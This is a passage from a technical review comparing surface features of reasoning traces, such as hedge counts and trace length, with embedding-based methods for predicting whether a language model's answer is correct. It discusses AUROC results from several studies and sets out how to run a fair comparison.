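Trace length is a tougher baseline because it needs no dictionary. Combined with stated confidence, it came within 0.015 of the fused score, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The fused score did better on full traces (p = 0.026) and slightly worse on summaries. If a provider supplies only summaries, these results give little reason to build dictionaries instead of counting words.

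Pandey and colleagues don't report an AUROC for the number of hedges alone or for hedges per 100 words, so it is unclear how much the checking phrases, the main new idea in the ratio, contribute. Comparing the ratio with both of these scores on the same traces would help show this.

### Traces without hedges

Traces that contain no phrase from the hedge dictionary have a ratio of 0, however many checks they contain. Of 1,384 such traces, 1,330 (96.1%) led to a correct answer. Accuracy over all 5,455 traces was about 80.5%, as implied by the gain that Pandey and colleagues report for their complete system.

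By these figures, traces with at least one hedge were still right about 75% of the time. A hedge was therefore only a weak sign of an error, although having no hedges was a strong sign of a correct answer. Scoring traces only by whether they contained a hedge would give an AUROC of about 0.63 on the pooled traces.

Models differed greatly in how often they produced a trace without hedges:

| Model | Share of traces without hedges | Accuracy of those traces | 95% interval |
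|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 90.3% | 75–97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.7% | 96.1% | 89–99% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 30.2% | 96.1% | 93–98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25.7% | 96.6% | 93–98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 98.1% | 96–99% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.9% | 94.8% | 92–97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 57.1% | 25–84% |
| All | 25.4% | 96.1% | 95–97% |

Claude and Grok produced 60% of the traces without hedges but 29% of all traces. If these two models were more accurate overall, the gap between 96.1% and 80.5% is partly due to which models wrote the traces. The pooled interval is also too narrow, because the seven models answered the same 798 questions and their errors are unlikely to be independent.

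Traces without hedges may also just be short traces from easy questions. To test whether hedges add information about correctness beyond trace length, a researcher could compare the accuracy of a model's traces without hedges with the accuracy of an equal number of its shortest traces.

#### The corrected figure

Pandey and colleagues also give a corrected accuracy of 99.4%. One person re-examined the 54 answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong and attributed 30 to grading problems or faulty answer keys and 16 to ambiguous questions, leaving 8 real errors. If the ambiguous cases count as errors, accuracy is 98.3%.

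This correction could only raise the figure, because nobody re-examined the 1,330 answers marked right. Some of those may be wrong answers that match a faulty key. Nobody re-examined the traces with hedges either, and correcting their labels would probably raise their accuracy above 75%. The uncorrected 96.1% is the right number to compare with other results, and Pandey and colleagues treat it as their main figure.

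#### Calibration and test traces

The 90 traces used to build each model's dictionaries came from the same three question sets as the test traces. Three models have scored answers for 797 or all 798 of the questions, so some of their test traces, up to 11%, must also have been used to build the dictionaries.

The overlap is less serious than it would be for a classifier trained on right and wrong answers, because the dictionaries were built without the answer key. They could still include vocabulary specific to these questions. Pandey and colleagues tested this by building dictionaries from 90 traces on MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems, and applying them to the original questions. The average AUROC of the fused score fell by less than 0.01 for six models and by 0.04 for Gemini. This is reassuring for the fused score, but stated confidence makes up half of that score and could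 hide a larger drop in the ratio. The researchers don't report the accuracy of traces without hedges under these dictionaries.

#### Using the result to accept answers

The complete system immediately accepts an answer if its trace has no hedges, except for Gemini, which had too few of them. It accepts other answers if their fused score is above the average from the 90 calibration traces, and passes the rest to a person or another model. It accepted 70.7% of answers, and 89.7% of those were right.

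For 1,000 questions, this means accepting about 634 right answers and 73 wrong ones. The system would hold back about 122 wrong answers and 171 right ones. A hospital might find 73 accepted errors far too many, while the developers of a trivia app might not want to recheck 293 answers. Changing the threshold shifts the balance between errors accepted and right answers held back.

Among traces with at least one hedge, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.718 for stated confidence, so much of the ratio's value comes from identifying traces without hedges. The fused score still reached 0.757 on traces with hedges, which suggests that the errors of the ratio and stated confidence only partly overlap.

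### Summaries written by providers

When a company shows only a summary of a model's reasoning, the number of hedges depends on the summariser as well as the model. A summary may turn "maybe it's 12, no, wait, 14" into "calculated the result as 14", removing the doubt expressed in the original. 35.4% of summaries contained no hedges, compared with 17.7% of full traces, though the models also differed.

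The ratio was less accurate on summaries, with an average AUROC of 0.729 compared with 0.767 on full traces, and it depended more on the choice of dictionary. With only the seed words, its AUROC for Claude on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.834 to 0.700, so a short general list of hedges is a poor choice for summaries.

Gemini's summaries were the hardest case. Very few contained no hedges, which Pandey and colleagues attribute to the summaries being so compressed that they offered few phrases for the dictionaries. However, Gemini also had the lowest cut-off for the hedge dictionary, 0.05 compared with 0.08 to 0.20 for the others. The low cut-off may have let in phrases that don't express doubt, so that fewer summaries had a hedge count of zero.

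A provider can also change its summariser without changing the underlying model, which is another reason to recheck a threshold regularly.

### Other subjects and images

Results from mathematics or mixed reasoning questions may not hold in other fields. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoRA*, a study on training models to be confident only when their reasoning supports the answer. They used cross-validated logistic regression to predict correctness from surface features of the reasoning, using 500 multiple-choice questions each from MathQA (mathematics), MedQA (medical licensing exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science).

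The table gives AUROC for the original models and for versions trained with CoRA, the researchers' method.

| Question set | Version | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | original | 0.820 | 0.665 | 0.694 |
| MathQA | CoRA | 0.846 | 0.741 | 0.695 |
| MedQA | original | 0.588 | 0.552 | 0.537 |
| MedQA | CoRA | 0.572 | 0.591 | 0.554 |
| OpenBookQA | original | 0.610 | 0.495 | 0.560 |
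| OpenBookQA | CoRA | 0.627 | 0.581 | 0.503 |

With 500 answers, chance can easily move an AUROC by 0.05 or 0.06, so several of the medicine and science results are indistinguishable from guessing. Xiong and colleagues suggest that correctness in these subjects depends more on knowledge that doesn't show in the wording. A model can describe the wrong drug as fluently as the right one, whereas a failed calculation may lead to restarts and corrections.

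Training can also change how well hedging predicts correctness within a subject. On MathQA, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 fell from 0.665 to 0.592 after training that rewarded only correct answers, but rose to 0.741 after CoRA. These are single training runs on 200 examples, and newer models have superseded Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Even so, a classifier fitted to one version of a model may work much worse on the next.

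For questions about images, surface features did not help at all in *Diversity Matters* (Tong, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, Gemma 3 12B and Pixtral 12B on six sets of multiple-choice questions about diagrams, mathematics and general topics. Each model reasoned through every question 16 times, and three rules used the text to select one response:

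- the number of "pivot words", such as "alternatively"
- the length of the response
- a composite of pivot words, vague words, length and lexical diversity

None of the rules consistently improved on an ordinary response, but taking the most common of the 16 answers raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Tong and colleagues think the main difficulty is visual. If a model misreads a chart, careful reasoning from the wrong number still leads to a wrong answer.

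This is a harder test than the AUROC comparisons above, because a feature that only tracks question difficulty can't help to choose among answers to the same question. The rules also favoured longer responses, following earlier work that treated length as a sign of thorough reasoning, but Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found more errors in longer traces on Omni-MATH. Researchers therefore need labelled examples to check whether greater length or more words like "alternatively" are associated with correct or incorrect answers before using these features to select an answer.

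## Comparing surface features with embeddings as predictors of correctness

An embedding depends on every word of a text, so it can capture doubt in phrases that no lexicon lists. It also captures the text's subject, style and other properties, and a predictor may use any of these. The three main ways to predict correctness from embeddings are to train a classifier on them, to measure how far apart the embeddings of several answers to the same question are, and to measure how close the embedding of a reasoning trace comes to that of each candidate answer.

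| Method | Outputs per question | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging rate | one | a lexicon |
| Classifier on embeddings | one | answers marked right or wrong |
| Spread of answers | about ten | nothing |
| Distance to candidates | one or more traces | candidate answers and some labels |

All four also need some labelled answers if the researcher wants to choose a threshold with a known error rate.

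### How the three methods work

#### A classifier on the embedded text

The simplest classifier is a logistic regression. For an embedding with d numbers x₁ to x_d,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b))).

The program learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled answers. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, 0.6 and −0.2, with weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of 0.5. The sum would be 1.5 and the probability 0.82.

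The main embedding model used in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) produces 3,072 numbers per text. With 500 labelled answers, a classifier on these numbers has more weights than examples, so it can usually fit its training labels perfectly even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the classifier on questions left out of training. A hedging rate needs only one weight, and a few hundred labelled answers are enough to estimate it reasonably well.

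#### The spread of several answers

If a model gives very different answers to the same question, at least some of them must be wrong. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) describe a general method based on this idea. It samples several answers, measures the similarity of each pair, and turns the similarities into a score. They measured similarity by word overlap or with a model that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Later methods use embeddings instead.

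Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, treat each embedded answer as an arrow of length 1 and compute the volume of the box that the arrows span. In its simplest form,

Semantic Volume = log det(G + 10⁻¹⁰ I),

where G is the table of cosine similarities between all pairs of answers (1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles), det is the determinant and I is the identity matrix. For two answers with similarity c, the determinant of G is 1 − c². It is 0.10 if the similarity is 0.95 and 0.75 if the similarity is 0.5, so more varied answers get a higher score.

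The tiny added term prevents the logarithm of zero when two answers are identical, but exact copies can still distort the score. Ten near-paraphrases with pairwise similarities of 0.9 score −18.5, and ten more varied answers with similarities of 0.5 score −4.5. If one answer in the second set is an exact copy of another, that set's score drops to −26.3, which makes it look more uniform than the first. The full method first reduces the embeddings to fewer dimensions, which can remove this effect. Copies are common among short answers, so the effect is worth checking for there.

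Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, measure a different volume. Their program finds a few extreme points, called archetypes, such that weighted averages of them reproduce the embedded answers as closely as possible. The score is

(1 / d) × log(volume of the shape with the archetypes as corners + a tiny constant),

where d is the number of dimensions of that shape. With three archetypes the shape is a triangle. If its area is 0.02, the score is −1.96. If the answers move four times as far apart, the area grows to 0.32 and the score rises to −0.57.

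Phillips and colleagues show that the volume of a box spanned by the sides of such a shape exceeds the shape's own volume by a factor that depends only on the number of archetypes. They consider their tighter measure an advantage over Semantic Volume. But if every question has the same number of archetypes, this factor adds the same constant to the logarithm of each volume and can't change how the questions rank.

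Both methods give one score to a whole set of answers, so they can identify risky questions but can't show which answer to choose. Lin and colleagues call this kind of score "uncertainty" and a score for a particular answer "confidence". They report that confidence more reliably indicates whether that answer is right. Phillips and colleagues add a separate score for individual answers, based on how unusual each one is within its set.

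#### The distance to candidate answers

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues look at where a reasoning trace is heading:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without seeing the options. It does this four times.
2. A program cuts each trace into overlapping windows of 30 words, with a new window every 15 words, and embeds each window and each answer option.
3. For each option j, it computes the distance D_j = 1 − cosine similarity between the option and the next-to-last window, averaged over the four traces.
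4. It picks the option with the smallest distance and computes

confidence = exp(βD_pick) / Σ exp(βD_j),

where the sum covers all the options. The one parameter, β, comes from questions with known answers, and a negative value means that closer options are more likely to be right. On one dataset it was about −25. With that value, distances of 0.30, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.40 give the nearest option a confidence of 0.69, while distances of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 give it only 0.35.

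### The hedge ratio against the spread of answers

Pandey and colleagues also compared their hedge-to-verify ratio with both spread methods. They call the method of Phillips and colleagues Geometric Uncertainty. The table shows the average AUROC over the same seven models and three question sets.

| Score | Outputs per question | All | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 1 | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
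| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |
| Trace length | 1 | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Semantic Volume | 10 | 0.651 | 0.693 | 0.596 |
| Geometric Uncertainty | 10 | 0.636 | 0.662 | 0.600 |

The ratio beat Semantic Volume in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and question set, and Geometric Uncertainty in 20. The clearest exception was gpt-oss-20b on BIG-Bench Hard, where the ratio's AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.776 for Semantic Volume and 0.784 for Geometric Uncertainty. The significance tests cover only the combined score, not the ratio alone. The 21 results are not fully independent, but a lead this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

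The ratio's lead is smaller on a second measure, which reflects the accuracy of accepted answers across all possible thresholds. The ratio scored 0.888, Semantic Volume 0.875 and Geometric Uncertainty 0.871. A team that mainly wants its accepted answers to be reliable would notice less difference between the methods than it would expect from the AUROCs.

Sampling itself doesn't seem to be the problem, because semantic entropy also uses ten answers and did nearly as well as the ratio. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and accounts for the size of each group. The volume used in Geometric Uncertainty may not reflect group size, so a single odd answer could make a fairly consistent model look very uncertain. Suppose ten answers fall into three groups. If eight agree and the other two each differ, the groups form the same triangle as they would with a split of four, three and three. Geometric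 Uncertainty could then give both sets the same score, whereas semantic entropy would be 0.64 for the first and 1.09 for the second.

The question format may also have put the spread methods at a disadvantage. All the questions were multiple-choice or had similarly constrained answers, and embeddings of "(B)" and "(C)" capture little difference in meaning. Embedding the whole output would measure differences in explanation as well as in the answer. Pandey and colleagues don't state whether they embedded the answer or the whole output, or which embedding model they used for the two methods. The ratio, in contrast, had cut-offs tuned for each model. Free-form answers could give a different ranking.

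No measure of spread can detect an error that the model makes every time. Li and colleagues exclude confident errors from their study, and Phillips and colleagues describe spread as a proxy for the risk of error, not a guarantee that an answer is wrong. Hedge counts also miss these consistent errors if the model states them without hedging.

### Results for distance to candidates

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues tested their method on the medical questions in MedQA and the science questions in GPQA Diamond. For comparison, the last column gives the AUC of a simple measure of spread, the average similarity of the four embedded answers.

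| Questions | Model | Number | Distance to options | Similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,272 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| MedQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,271 | 0.753 | 0.549 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 117 | 0.710 | 0.530 |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 187 | 0.750 | 0.466 |

The distance clearly helps predict correctness, and the spread of the answers again does poorly. But these figures measure how well each predicts whether the option nearest to the trace is right, not whether the model's own answer is right. The model never saw the options, so it never chose one. The AUC of 0.821 here and the AUROC of 0.751 for the hedge ratio therefore measure different things, and comparing them can't show which method is better.

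On GPQA, vote share (the fraction of the four samples that gave the most common answer) did about as well as a more complex score that combined the distance with four measures of agreement and variation. Vote share had an AUC of 0.690 for Gemini and 0.747 for Claude, compared with 0.701 and 0.727 for the combined score. On held-out MedQA questions, the combined score did much better than vote share for Gemini (0.827 to 0.643, even though the vote used ten samples) and better by a smaller margin for Claude (0.759 to 0.712).

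#### Where the candidates come from

The method depends on having candidates from an outside source. On GPQA, the researchers also tried comparing each trace with its own condensed answer, and with the last 2,000 or so characters of its own text:

| Compared with | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer options | 0.710 | 0.750 |
| The model's own answer | 0.437 | 0.319 |
| The end of the model's own trace | 0.479 | 0.450 |

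Every AUC for the last two versions was below chance. A trace normally ends close to its own conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is right. The four samples also often gave the same short answer, so the method had no different answers to choose between.

Most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with answer options. For a version without options, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues had a second model propose candidate answers. Scores based on distances to these candidates and on vote shares had a median AUC of 0.67 across nine pairings of model and question set.

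Adding two further scores raises the median AUC to 0.78. One is "verbalization", the model's rating of its own confidence from 0 to 100. Despite the name, it doesn't involve hedges, so the study doesn't test them. The other, "coverage", reflects whether the candidate answers include the right one. As the paper describes it, a judge model determines this by comparing the candidates with the answer key. New questions have no answer key, so the 0.78 is not a good guide to how well the combined score would work in use.

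Distance also has trouble with confident errors. If none of the traces raises the right answer, they may all end close to the same wrong option. In all six combinations of model and question set in a follow-up analysis, the distance score tended to be higher for these errors than for errors where at least one trace had raised the right answer. A reviewer who starts with the least confident answers would therefore first reach the errors that the model was closest to correcting.

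### What embeddings add

Embeddings can match texts that share few words. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model is asked which city Zeus was the patron god of. "Olympia" and "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" give the same answer but share only one of eight different words, so their overlap is 0.125. A good embedding should give them a much higher similarity.

The results of Pandey and colleagues suggest that embeddings are useful for finding phrases to count. Their program used embeddings to add phrases to a set of seed words. Counting only the seed words lowered the ratio's AUROC from 0.733 to 0.659 for Claude on BIG-Bench Hard and from 0.720 to 0.678 for Grok on MMLU-Pro. The extra phrases made little difference once the ratio was combined with stated confidence. The score is still a count, so a researcher can read every match.

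An embedding also represents what the reasoning is about, which a hedge count does not measure. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues tested whether embeddings could identify the right answer in a set that included answers to similar questions. Embedding the question alone gave an AUC of 0.67–0.83, depending on the model and dataset. Using the end of the reasoning traces raised it to 0.80–0.92, so the reasoning adds information, although the question alone provides much of it.

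### What can go wrong

#### Learning which topics are hard

A classifier can predict correctness fairly well by recognising the subject of a question. Suppose a model correctly answers 40 of 100 chemistry questions and 90 of 100 history questions. Giving every history answer the same high score and every chemistry answer the same low score yields an AUROC of 0.77, even though the score doesn't distinguish between answers on the same subject. On the chemistry questions alone, its AUROC would be 0.5.

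Embeddings make it easy to predict correctness from the subject alone, because texts on the same subject lie close together. A hedge count can also vary by subject, for example if the model hedges more in chemistry, but it contains much less information about the subject. Knowing that chemistry answers are often wrong is useful if a company's questions will keep coming from the same mix of subjects. Relying on the subject becomes a problem when the subjects change or when a paper presents the score as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

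Boubnovski Martell and colleagues provide some evidence of how much difficulty matters. They adjusted their three combined scores for an estimate of each question's difficulty, based on how other models did on it. The median AUC over 18 combinations was 0.78 without the adjustment. With it, the AUCs ranged from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.72. They reasonably conclude that difficulty doesn't explain all of the scores' predictive power, but it seems to explain a substantial part.

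Shared vocabulary also contributes to the distance score's performance. On MedQA, the researchers replaced the content words with meaningless codes, using new codes for every question. The distance score's AUC fell from 0.848 to 0.673 for Gemini and from 0.760 to 0.666 for Claude. Its margin above chance (0.5) shrank by about half for Gemini and over a third for Claude. Part of that loss may come from giving the embedding model text it can't interpret, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the original performance came from matching medical terms.

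Length, in contrast, explained almost none of the result. Adjusting for it changed the AUC by at most 0.008.

#### Negation and small hedges

Adding "not" or "probably" to a 300-word answer may hardly change its embedding, because the subject and all the other words stay the same. Lin and colleagues point out that word overlap has a similar fault. "The bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" share four of their five distinct words, an overlap of 0.8, although they contradict each other.

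Embedding models represent words in context and can in principle do better than surface features, but training doesn't guarantee it. Even the trained sentence scorers that Belem and colleagues examined missed many small changes in certainty. A scorer trained on certainty should detect such changes more easily than a general embedding model, so this result is a reason to test an embedding model before relying on it.

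A researcher can test in an afternoon whether distances between embeddings measure doubt. The researcher takes 50 outputs and makes three altered copies of each: one without its hedges, one with its main claim negated, and one with a sentence rephrased but its meaning and certainty unchanged. If the rephrasing moves the embedding as far as the other two changes do, distance is a poor measure of doubt. A classifier trained on the embeddings might still detect it, because a classifier can learn to give weight to a small but consistent shift. The researcher can check this by training one to tell the original outputs from the copies without hedges, then testing it on outputs left out of the training.

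#### Dependence on the embedding model and settings

Two embedding models can give quite different distances for the same pair of texts. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues repeated one comparison with a second embedding model, E5-large-v2. Their combined score beat the vote share of eight samples by a median of 0.075 in AUC with the original model and 0.035 with E5. With E5, distance alone still beat the vote share in five of six cases, but by no more than 0.039.

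The choice of window can also reverse the result. The researchers decided in advance to use the next-to-last window because the last one often just restates the answer. On GPQA, closeness between the last window and an option was a sign that the option was wrong, while on MedQA and MMLU-Pro it was still a sign that the option was right.

A lexicon built with embeddings seems less sensitive to the choice of embedding model. When Pandey and colleagues tried three embedding models for two of their language models, the average AUROC of their combined score varied by 0.001 for Claude and 0.015 for Qwen3, though the ratio alone may vary more.

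#### Legibility

An embedding classifier has no matched words for a reviewer to check, and its 3,072 weights are hard to interpret on their own. A separate experiment with coded words was needed to show that vocabulary accounts for part of the distance score, and its result was only approximate.

Researchers can delete one sentence at a time, embed the remaining text again and record how much the predicted probability changes. This shows which sentences the prediction depends on, but not why. If deleting a sentence about enzyme kinetics changes the probability, the classifier may have been responding to an error in the chemistry or merely to the question's topic.

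### Hidden states

Researchers who can run the model themselves can use its hidden states instead of an embedding of its text. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write pairs of stories that express opposite concepts, such as honesty about one's limits and overclaiming. The difference between the average hidden states for the two concepts gives a feature vector, much like the confidence direction of Cheng and colleagues.

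The more closely a new text's hidden states align with this direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The researchers made 1,036 such vectors and applied them to Qwen3-8B's reasoning on 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 500 mathematics problems.

Correct and incorrect traces started at similar levels on two vectors related to uncertainty. After that, correct traces stayed less uncertain and moved sharply towards confidence near the end, while incorrect traces remained uncertain throughout. This suggests that the end of a trace is the most informative part. Researchers who count hedges could test this by scoring the last tenth of each trace separately.

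The published curves are averages, so they don't show how well the features would rank individual answers. Right answers also come more often from easy questions, which could produce the same pattern. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a high value may come from a related concept instead of the named one. The main practical obstacle is that companies selling access to their models generally provide only text.

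### A fair comparison

These studies do not settle whether a hedge count or a classifier trained on embeddings better predicts correctness from the same text. Pandey and colleagues compared hedges with the spread of answers, and Boubnovski Martell and colleagues did not count hedges. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on both kinds of feature, but only on answers supplied by a benchmark. A team with its own labelled outputs can compare the two directly.

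Both predictors should be tested on the same outputs and labels. If the lexicon covers the reasoning trace, the embedding should cover it too, and the label should be whether the model's own answer was right. Many embedding models cut off long inputs without warning, so it may be necessary to split a long trace into pieces and average their embeddings.

Researchers should split the data by question, keeping all outputs for a question in the same split, including outputs from different models. Otherwise, a classifier can predict the label of a test output from the labels of training outputs for the same question. Researchers should also use only the training split to choose the lexicon, the embedding model and every other setting.

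The comparison should include two baselines, the number of words and an embedding of the question without the answer. If the question alone predicts correctness as well as the trace does, the classifier has probably learned which questions are hard.

Surface features and embeddings are worth testing both separately and together. Putting two counts and 3,072 embedding numbers into one regression can hide the effect of the counts, because the penalty on large weights treats all the numbers alike. It is better to turn the embedding into a single score first, then combine that score with the hedging rate and the word count in a second regression. Each question's score used to fit the second regression must come from a classifier that was not trained on that question. Otherwise, the embedding will look more reliable than it is and get too much weight.

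To put an interval on the difference between the two AUROCs, the team randomly draws as many questions as the test set contains, with replacement, then computes both AUROCs and records the difference. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the differences. The team resamples questions instead of outputs because several outputs may share a question.

**Change the model and then the dataset.** The team keeps all the weights fixed and scores outputs from another model on the same kind of questions, then outputs on a different subject. These invented AUROCs show a pattern it might find:

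| Features | Original test set | New model | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Embedded question | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Hedging rate and word count | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Embedded trace and word count | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| All of these | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

On the original test set, the embedded trace beats the hedging rate by 0.07. But the embedded question alone reaches 0.74, so a large part of that advantage comes from recognising kinds of questions. On the new dataset, the embedded trace does worse than the hedging rate, and adding it to the hedging rate makes the predictions worse. The team could still use embeddings for the original kind of question, but would need new labels before using them on any other kind.

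Real losses may be smaller. When Boubnovski Martell and colleagues moved their distance and vote scores to another setting on the same benchmark, the median AUC fell from 0.696 to 0.663, and on a different benchmark it was 0.659. But those scores use only four numbers per question, and a classifier with thousands of weights can depend on its training data in many more ways.
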